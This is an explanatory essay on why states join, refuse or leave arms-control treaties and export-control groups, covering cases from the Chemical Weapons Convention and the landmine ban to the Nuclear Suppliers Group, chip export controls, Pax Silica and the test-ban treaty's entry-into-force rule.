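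Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States prepared air strikes against the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. Syria deposited its instrument of accession on 14 September, and the convention took effect for it thirty days later. By the following summer it had shipped out the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. These made up most of its arsenal, but the government kept some chemical weapons and went on using them. International investigators concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, and in 2021 the parties to the convention suspended Syria's voting rights.

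Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but has not ratified it. At the time, Syria and Egypt were thought to have chemical weapons, and neither had signed. Israel also worried about the convention's challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a search of almost any site in another. A hostile government could have used one to get inspectors into Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. Syria has since joined, which weakens the concern about neighbors' chemical weapons, but ratifying would still expose Israel to challenge inspections.

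Egypt refuses to join the Chemical Weapons Convention until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt ratified that treaty in 1981 without getting a similar commitment from Israel, and it does not want to give up more leverage without getting something in return. Israel has little reason to give up a nuclear arsenal in exchange for Egypt giving up a chemical one. The convention bars its parties from selling some chemicals to outsiders, but this harms either country far less than it thinks joining would.

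### When inspections keep states out

Israel's concern about Dimona illustrates a common difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information to attack it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another tries to detect this. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state that might arm will keep to a deal only if

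[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the state would be after success than after punishment, and k is the cost of trying. S, on the left, is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward. The cheating state loses this reward if its effort succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if its rival detects the effort first, which happens with probability τ.

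Suppose that λ is 0.1, G is 100 and k is 2, so the temptation to cheat is 8. If S is 20, the expected loss from cheating is 2 + 18τ, where τ is the chance of detection, and the deal holds if τ is at least a third. If spies would detect cheating only a fifth of the time, the deal needs inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where the state keeps its missiles. If this makes an attack so tempting that the inspecting state must receive 15 of the 20 to keep the deal, only 5 is left to reward the inspected state. That state would then lose only 5 by cheating even if detection were certain, which is less than the temptation of 8, so no deal is possible.

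Coe and Vaynman found that states avoided inspections that could expose their weaknesses. Their evidence comes from three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after 1991 because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreements limited only battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each side could monitor for itself. Other factors must have mattered, since governments often have domestic reasons to continue an arms programme, but the argument explains why a state with no violations to hide might still refuse to join a treaty.

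### Leaving the landmine ban

Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. Russia never joined, and five of Russia's neighbours have left since 2025. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, whose withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. About 160 states remain in the treaty.

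Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). The mines are cheap, at €100 each, and will be made in Finland (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*), so foreign suppliers could not have stopped the purchase by refusing to sell.

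Russia was already outside the treaty when Finland and Poland joined in 2012, so its absence alone does not explain why they left. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) study of the Finnish decision, found several causes, including political changes in Finland and the United States, but put most weight on new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. The five countries wanted mines to slow an invading army, and might have wanted them even if Russia had joined the ban and given up its own. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided in 2025 to stay in. A state that stays outside a treaty and keeps the weapon can thus lead parties to withdraw, but the danger has to look immediate, and even then governments may judge it differently.

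Ukraine is a party too, but it cannot legally leave during the war. A state must give six months' notice to leave, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine has instead declared the treaty "suspended". Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. The rule protects civilians when armies most want to use mines, but it also gives governments that fear a war a reason to leave before one starts, as the five did.

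Zaghloul contrasts Finland's return to mines with its support for global control of AI. The two positions can be consistent, since a government can reasonably want a treaty that binds its main rival and leave one that does not.

### Does joining change what states do?

States that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty rarely try to build nuclear weapons, but many of them never wanted to. Suppose 90 out of 100 states have no interest in the bomb and all join, while the other 10 want it and stay out. Every state that builds the bomb will then be outside the treaty, even though the treaty has not changed any state's decision about whether to build it.

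Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments. Governments that accepted the rule mostly obeyed it, but she found that this was largely because they had accepted it when they were already able and willing to obey. Researchers estimating the effect of an agreement therefore have to account for whatever led states to sign it.

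The evidence on who joins arms treaties gives good reason for this worry. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from areas such as Latin America and Africa. They followed the 109 states eligible to join one over time and found that states involved in military conflicts, or with the resources for a nuclear programme, were less likely to ratify. States that expected a future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to. An earlier working paper on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Leaders and Laggards* by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, also linked states' decisions to join to their security and economic concerns.

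Studies disagree on whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains its members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few states have tried to build nuclear weapons, and they did so in secret, so changing the estimated start date of one programme can change a study's result.

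In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that states choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given the country's circumstances, and then compared members with outsiders that had been about equally likely to join. An outsider had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

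CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question. The comparison is fair only if the researchers have measured everything that matters, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their finding, but a government's private intention to build a bomb could well have an effect that large.

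South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had given up their programmes or opened them to inspection before they joined the treaty, which supports the sceptics. But the treaty may have helped more by binding later governments. A leader who inherits membership and wants a bomb has to hide the work from inspectors or expel them, and expelling them alerts every rival. According to CSIS, no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. The treaty probably restrains some states, but less than the sixfold difference suggests.

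Pressure from the superpowers may account for much of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's effect. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and that the United States and the Soviet Union coerced the few that did not. The superpowers could do this only because so few states resisted, and they acted together so that neither could exploit the other's efforts. Data on how they reacted when states failed to join or comply supported the theory. Unlike many earlier studies, the paper concludes that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

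Reviewers in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, found much of Coe and Vaynman's argument convincing but raised doubts. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' cooperation to trouble with newly nuclear allies, France and China. The historian Leopoldo Nuti replied that the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany, and that both sides wanted stability once each could destroy the other. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, asked what would happen if the United States stopped supporting enforcement or China did not share American aims.

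Her question has become more pressing. A January 2026 Quincy Institute brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation behind the treaty. In May, the treaty's eleventh review conference became the third in a row to end without agreement on a final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

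According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language that faulted Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, which Egypt wanted in order to pressure Israel. None of these failures changed the parties' obligations, because they had extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

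## Export-control groups, whose members choose who enters

Many arms treaties work only if states that could supply a weapons programme refuse to do so. Once several countries could make the sensitive goods, one country's refusal achieved little, so suppliers formed groups to coordinate what they would not sell. These export-control groups are not treaties, and a government can join only if every existing member agrees.

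### What an outside supplier can charge

Suppose a government would pay up to 100 for a machine that makes missile parts and costs 40 to build. If several countries sell the machine, competition keeps the price close to 40. If all but one of them belong to an export-control group and refuse to sell, the remaining supplier can charge almost 100 and make a profit of nearly 60, as a firm outside a price cartel profits when its members restrict sales.

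The buyer still gets its machine, though it has less money left for the rest of its programme. If a second country outside the group also makes the machine, the two compete, the price falls back towards 40, and the members have lost their sales while barely hindering the buyer. The controls do more if the outsider's machine is worse. If the buyer would pay only 55 for it, the outsider earns at most 15 and the buyer gets a poor machine. A group therefore needs every country that makes a good substitute as members, and gains little from admitting countries that make none.

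Since 2022, for example, Chinese firms have sold Russia many of the machine tools and electronic parts that Western governments barred their own companies from selling there, often at much higher prices than other customers pay.

An outside supplier will give up such a profit if joining is worth more. Members usually have something to offer, because a country with an advanced industry also needs to buy parts and technology. If buying from members is worth 80 to that country, the threat of losing access outweighs a profit of 60 on the machine.

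### CoCom and the neutral states

The United States and its allies used this kind of pressure during the Cold War. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep weapons and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. By the end its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Any member could veto another's sale of an item on the embargo list.

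Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out of CoCom because membership would have compromised their neutrality. Their companies could have sold the Soviet Union goods that CoCom members would not, or passed on goods they had bought in the West. But those companies depended on Western materials and components. In 1951 American officials pressed Switzerland into a confidential understanding, the Hotz-Linder agreement, under which the Swiss stopped exporting the most sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc and limited their sales of some others.

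In the 1980s the United States also began to let countries outside CoCom buy American technology under the same easier licensing rules as members if they adopted comparable controls. Austria, Finland and Switzerland tightened their controls and qualified. They had no vote on the embargo list, but they could remain officially neutral and keep their supply of American technology.

CoCom membership didn't guarantee compliance. In 1987 it emerged that two companies from member countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994, when its members wanted to work with the countries it had been set up against.

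### Criteria and vetoes

Four groups now coordinate most of the controls on weapons technology.

| Group | Started | What its members control | Members | India joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and related goods | 48 | No |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 43, including the EU | January 2018 |
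| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 | June 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 | December 2017 |

"Dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses, like a machine tool that can shape car parts or missile parts.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on its joining procedure in 1993. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, members must agree by consensus to invite a state, and the state must accept the group's guidelines in full. The Hans India's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015) lists some of the factors members consider, including whether the applicant can supply the listed goods or has them passing through its territory, whether it enforces its own export laws, and whether it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a similar regional treaty. These are factors to weigh, so an applicant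 that satisfies all of them can still fail to get in.

The missile group, the MTCR, works in much the same way. Teams from four member countries visit the applicant's capital to discuss its controls. The group has no observer category, so an applicant cannot sit in on meetings while it waits. The Australia Group expects applicants to belong to the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Wassenaar considers whether an applicant makes or exports arms or related industrial equipment. All four groups admit members by consensus, so one objection is enough to keep a state out.

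Members can no longer veto one another's sales, as they could under CoCom. Each government issues its own export licences, and members tell one another which sales they have refused so that a buyer can't just go to the next supplier. This depends on members reporting refusals promptly. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a 2002 finding by American government auditors that 65 per cent of the missile group's members were not reporting refusals on time, and describes slow reporting as a continuing problem.

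### Controls without a vote

An outside state can promise to follow a group's guidelines and control lists without becoming a member, which is called unilateral adherence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states that adherence brings "no rights or privileges", and it doesn't check whether the state keeps its promise, though it is willing to tell adherents about changes to the lists. But a state must adhere before it can become a member, so an applicant starts turning away customers without knowing whether the group will admit it.

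Few states have adhered formally. The missile group created an official procedure for adhering in 2014, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2022) found that only three states had used it. The group's website now lists four adherents: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Three of these are EU members, and EU law already obliged them to control the same goods, so they gave up very little by adhering. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* adds that Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia have adhered less formally.

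A state that adheres to a group's rules without being a member is the opposite of a free rider. It bears the burden of restricting its exports but has no say in setting the rules, while the members benefit from having one fewer supplier outside the rules.

### India's three admissions and one refusal

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers began meeting the next year. In 1992 they agreed to sell nuclear goods to any state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted inspections of its whole nuclear programme. This shut out India, which would not open its weapons plants to inspectors.

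The United States later wanted India as a partner against China and as a customer for reactors. In September 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India from the 1992 rule, over the doubts of members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, continue its pause in nuclear testing and follow the group's guidelines. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, members must regularly tell the group which transfers to India they have approved.

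India could now buy uranium and reactors abroad and keep its weapons, but it still had no vote on the rules. In 2011 the members tightened their guidelines on selling technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty one of the conditions. India objected but could not block the change.

India had also promised in 2008 to follow the missile group's guidelines, and it applied to join in June 2015. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* reports that Italy blocked the application that October. Italy and India were then in a bitter dispute over two Italian marines accused of killing two Indian fishermen. India let the second marine go home in May 2016 and joined the group a month later. The timing strongly suggests that Italy's objection had little to do with missiles. India then entered Wassenaar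 and the Australia Group without much trouble.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016. The United States and its allies pressed the other members to agree, but China refused, arguing that members must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, China's close partner, applied the same month. Some members feared that India, once admitted, would use its own veto to keep Pakistan out permanently. Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes how a former chairman of the group tried to get India to promise not to do this. The attempt failed, and China's position hardened. More than ten years after applying, India is still not a member.

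China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but to none of the three groups that admitted India. Rivalry therefore explains India's record better than the quality of its export controls, which were much the same in all four cases. But China's legal argument has some basis, because the nuclear group's rules are closely tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India rejects. Carnegie Endowment (2016) had already warned that the 2008 exemption left the group's purpose unclear and that the group needed a policy for candidates outside the treaty.

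### China's missile application

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime the same year, promising to follow its guidelines. The Arms Control Association reports that members rejected the application because Chinese companies were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea. NTI describes the application as still under review. The two accounts may differ little in practice, because the group decides by consensus and can leave an application undecided for decades. India, which joined in 2016, can also veto the application.

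In the participation game, any state may join, but too few want to. Export-control groups differ because their members choose who enters, and China and India wanted to join but could not. Membership brings benefits that can be withheld from outsiders, including a vote on the control lists, information about export licences other countries have refused, and the power to block a rival. A newcomer with a veto can also leave existing members worse off, so they have a reason to keep it out even when it would gain by joining.

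But refusing a large supplier has drawbacks. Because China is outside the missile group, it doesn't exchange information with members about refused sales, and it can decide for itself how strictly to apply the guidelines. Members could reasonably have preferred this to giving China a vote and access to their intelligence while its companies were still selling to North Korea.

The Arms Control Association has proposed fixed membership criteria, so that a government couldn't block an applicant over an unrelated dispute. Such criteria would have helped India in 2015. They would help less in the nuclear group, where members would first have to agree on whether to require membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China could veto that decision too.

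### How a single member can stop the lists from changing

Control lists go out of date quickly, so these groups have to keep agreeing on changes. If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of blocking any given change, a group of seven, the missile group's original size, would pass 87 per cent of changes (0.98⁷). With its present 35 members, it would pass only 49 per cent (0.98³⁵). A member that objects to everything blocks every change, whatever the size of the group. Observer Research Foundation's *India's Participation in the NSG* similarly argues that a group run by consensus has to admit only states that share its position on the spread of weapons.

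SIPRI found that the missile group's membership had largely stopped growing since the early 2000s because its members could not agree on whom to admit. Wassenaar included Russia from the start, in the hope that former opponents would show restraint together. But since invading Ukraine, another member, in 2022, Russia has held up many of the additions that other members wanted to make to its control lists. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member. According to the European Leadership Network, the rift with Russia also prevented members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group from agreeing on even a public statement after their 2022 meeting.

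Agreed changes can also be slow to take effect, because each government has to put them into its own law. Carnegie Endowment (2015) reports that the United States normally takes about six months. It did not publish even a proposed rule until May 2015 for controversial controls that Wassenaar members had agreed to in December 2013.

Governments have increasingly worked around Russia. About 40 countries coordinated their restrictions on exports to Russia. From 2023, Spain, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and the United States also adopted very similar national controls on goods such as quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips, without a Wassenaar agreement. In September 2025 the European Commission added such goods to the EU's common list.

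The American version of these controls rewards countries that adopt them. Since September 2024, companies have not needed a licence to ship many of the goods from the United States to countries with equivalent controls. American officials decide which countries qualify, so no other government has a veto. The neutral states got much the same offer in the 1980s.

### Chip controls among three suppliers

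Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Because the suppliers are in so few countries, governments can coordinate export controls without a large group.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. American equipment companies lost business, while for a time Japanese and Dutch competitors could still sell similar machines. The United States therefore pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales too, and the three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Acting under their own laws, Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands restricted more of ASML's machines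 from September. The United States also had rules that could apply to foreign companies without their governments' consent, which gave Japan and the Netherlands another reason to agree.

Even coordination among three allies left large gaps. Chinese companies bought heavily before the new rules took effect and kept buying older machines that the rules did not cover. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

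The three governments also disagree about how much more to restrict. In December 2025 the United States announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. This makes it harder for the United States to ask the Dutch and Japanese to give up more of their own sales. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reported continuing tension with the Netherlands over the MATCH Act, an American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

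### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI more secure. Older export-control groups were not set up to do this. The German Marshall Fund's *National Security Challenges* argues that controls on dual-use goods were not meant to cover dependence on a rival's supply chains.

Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines, Finland, Norway and Sweden among the additions. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that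 at a summit in June, the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were about to sign.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* has no entry clause, criteria or voting rule. In practice, a state joins when the United States invites it. India was not among the first signatories. The American ambassador said in January 2026 that India would be invited, and India signed in February (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

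Entry is quick partly because signatories commit to little. They say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but they don't define a trusted partner or promise any particular supply. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The article also reports strong French criticism that the initiative would increase Europe's dependence on the United States.

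The material rewards are still small. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department has also proposed a system, starting in Panama, that would verify cargo and speed approved shipments through customs. If it works, it could give companies a practical reason to want their governments to cooperate.

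On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is more concerned with keeping technology from leaking. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the seven founders. The ten agreed to set up five working groups, including one on protecting technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no trade bans or treaty obligations. Any restrictions will therefore need further decisions by the ten governments.

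*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten an "exclusive small circle" and argued that excluding China would raise costs and lose their companies customers. The chip controls have shown that lost sales are a real cost. A more immediate weakness is that the Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers, have not signed. Taiwan took part in the June summit only as a non-signatory, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

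## Entry-into-force thresholds and the order in which states join

Seven countries could launch Pax Silica by themselves because it committed them to very little. When a treaty imposes heavy obligations, its drafters usually set an entry-into-force threshold, so that it binds nobody until enough states have joined. The threshold may be a number of states, a share of the activity the treaty limits, or a list of specific states that must join. It protects the states that ratify first from being bound while others stay out, but it can also let one government delay the treaty for all the others.

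### The threshold in the ten-state example

In the participation game with ten identical states, parties do less when few others join. Many real treaties instead set fixed obligations. Suppose a treaty requires 10 units of effort from every party. A state that joined alone would end up with 19 − 50 = −31, compared with 9.5 if there were no treaty. Five parties would get 5 each, still worse than no treaty, but six would get 14 each. A threshold of six therefore makes it safe to ratify early, because no state has to act until enough have joined to make each party better off than with no treaty.

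But each state would rather let six others join, because once the treaty is in force, a party gets 14 and an outsider gets 63.5.

A threshold of ten removes this temptation. The treaty then fails unless all ten states join, so a state compares 50 with 9.5 and joins. It loses nothing by ratifying even if it suspects that another state will refuse, because the treaty would bind nobody if that state refused.

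The threshold has the same weakness as the threat to dissolve a treaty when one state leaves. The other nine do better by going ahead, with 41.5 each instead of 9.5. A state that expects them to write a new treaty without it will stay out, because it gets 81.5 outside and only 50 if it joins. The threshold still has some force, because nine governments would have to negotiate again and take a new text through their parliaments. That could take years, but the delay won't deter a state that stands to gain this much.

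The threshold also affects how much the last state can demand to join. If the other nine can proceed without it, its membership is worth 8.5 to each of them, or 76.5 in total, and it needs at least 31.5 to join. If the treaty cannot start without it, its membership is worth 40.5 to each of them, or 364.5 in total. The last state would then gain from joining even without compensation, but it may refuse in the hope of getting part of that sum.

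### Numbers, weights and names

| Treaty | States that had to ratify | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11, with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |
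| Paris Agreement | 55, with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 |

Article 16 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* set 1 January 1989 as the earliest starting date, and the treaty entered into force that day. The required share of 1986 consumption mattered more than the required number of ratifying states, because a few industrial countries used most of the chemicals. Companies in those countries could support ratification knowing that most of their foreign competitors would face limits on the same day. China and India had used too little in 1986 to delay the start, so they stayed out and bargained for payments after the treaty was in force.

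The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states to enter into force, so it could take effect without the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles. Such a rule lets a treaty take effect quickly and gives no state a veto, but a party may have to disarm before its rival does.

The Paris Agreement kept the Kyoto Protocol's 55 per cent emissions threshold but counted emissions from every country. China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18, so the agreement could have entered into force even without both, but not if Russia had also refused. Joining was also easy because each country sets its own target.

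### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

Under Kyoto's formula, the United States had 36 per cent of the industrial countries' emissions and Russia had 17 per cent, so neither could block the treaty alone. After President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, the remaining industrial countries could not reach the required 55 per cent without Russia.

The treaty required Russia only to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third with the collapse of Soviet industry. Russia could also sell its unused allowance, although this was worth much less once the United States, the largest likely buyer, had pulled out. Some officials still opposed the treaty, including President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, who argued that the limits would hold back growth.

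Russia used its position to get better terms. In July 2001 the other governments agreed to credit it with up to 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year for the management of its forests. Russia wanted more, and in November they raised the figure to 33 million. Russia also needed the European Union's agreement to join the World Trade Organization. The two sides settled their terms in May 2004, and the EU accepted that Russia would raise its low domestic gas prices only gradually. Putin said the same day that Russia would move faster on Kyoto. He denied that the two issues were a package, but acknowledged that the EU's concessions had helped.

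Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in November 2004, which raised the share of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions covered by ratifications from 44 to 62 per cent, and the treaty entered into force 90 days later. The other parties had made concessions to Russia and got a working treaty but hardly any Russian cuts, because much of Russia's 1990 emissions came from factories that had since closed. Russia's own reward, WTO membership, did not come until 2012.

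### The test ban's 44 names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. Thirty years later, nine are missing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports:

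- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

So far, 179 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, most recently Tonga in August 2026. None of them is a party yet, because the treaty is not in force. This made it easy for Russia to revoke its ratification. A party that wanted to withdraw would have to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but Russia only had to pass a law. It cited the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Sputnik's *俄外交部：因美國等一些國家立場，《全面禁止核試驗條約》生效前景不明* (2026) reported in September that Russia's foreign ministry still blames the United States above all for the delay.

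UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations by Rebecca Johnson, explains where the list came from. China, Russia and Britain insisted that the treaty bind the five recognised nuclear powers as well as India, Israel and Pakistan. Pakistan wanted assurance that India would be bound, and several Middle Eastern states wanted the same for Israel. The chairman, Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, looked for a neutral rule that would cover all eight. His first draft listed states that would host important monitoring stations. India then withdrew its stations from the network, so Ramaker instead listed states that were taking part in the talks and had nuclear reactors.

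The new rule left out Iraq because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify. The negotiators clearly understood that each government on the list could veto the treaty's entry into force, but they still listed 44. Peru and Bangladesh were on the list because they had research reactors.

Ramaker had also suggested a way for the treaty to take effect without all the required states. If they had not all joined after five years, it would take effect once it had 75 ratifications, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference. The conference could then bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote, and any state that disagreed could postpone its own membership until the original condition was met. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected this. The final text provides only for conferences on how to speed up ratification, which states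 have held about every two years since 1999.

India called the entry-into-force rule unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, according to *History of the Treaty*, a page by the UN's disarmament office. The legal objection was weak, because the negotiators put on record that the rule created no obligations for a state that stayed out. But the rule did put political pressure on India, and the British ambassador reportedly made things worse by telling India's delegate that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". India might have refused anyway, since it also objected that the nuclear powers had set no date for disarming, and it tested weapons two years later. A more flexible rule might not have won India over, but it would have kept India's refusal from delaying the treaty's entry into force for everyone else.

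Johnson believes that China, Russia and Britain would have accepted a less rigid rule if someone had brokered one in time. At the end of June 1996, Britain's government told its ambassador to be more flexible, but by then the talks were almost over.

The delay in bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) into force has weakened verification more than restraint. States have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty's monitoring network is already running, but the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site at short notice until the treaty is in force. This year the United States accused China of conducting a very small test in June 2020, and the seismic data cannot settle whether it took place. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing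 in response to alleged Chinese and Russian tests. A looser entry-into-force threshold would have helped only if China had joined, because inspectors would have had no right to enter a test site in a state outside the treaty.

### When early joiners bring in others

Johnson (2009) argues in the article *Unfinished Business* that holdouts are more likely to join a treaty already in force than to be brought in by a rule meant to compel them. The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports this. In October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which meant the convention would enter into force on 29 April 1997. The United States now risked missing a seat on the first executive council, and its chemical companies faced a coming ban on trade with non-members. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April, and the government ratified it the next day. Pakistan, Iran and Russia joined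 before the end of the year. The United States had other reasons to join, since it had helped write the convention and had already decided to destroy its stockpile, but the deadline gave it a reason not to delay further.

The test ban would have less to offer if it took effect without the holdouts, because it has no trade ban and outsiders benefit from other states' restraint anyway. Around 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation relayed the argument that each new ratification would make American approval easier to secure. The number of ratifications has risen by 30 since Johnson's article, but the United States has still not ratified.

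Early joiners have the most influence when each new party gives outsiders more to lose, as with the ozone treaty's trade bans, and very little when a holdout is waiting for a particular rival. Pakistan has said it will join the nuclear test ban treaty when India does, while China seems to be waiting for the United States and perhaps India. Indonesia ratified in 2012 without waiting for the others, but no other state whose ratification is required for the treaty to enter into force has ratified since. A recent declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expresses regret over the many years without progress.

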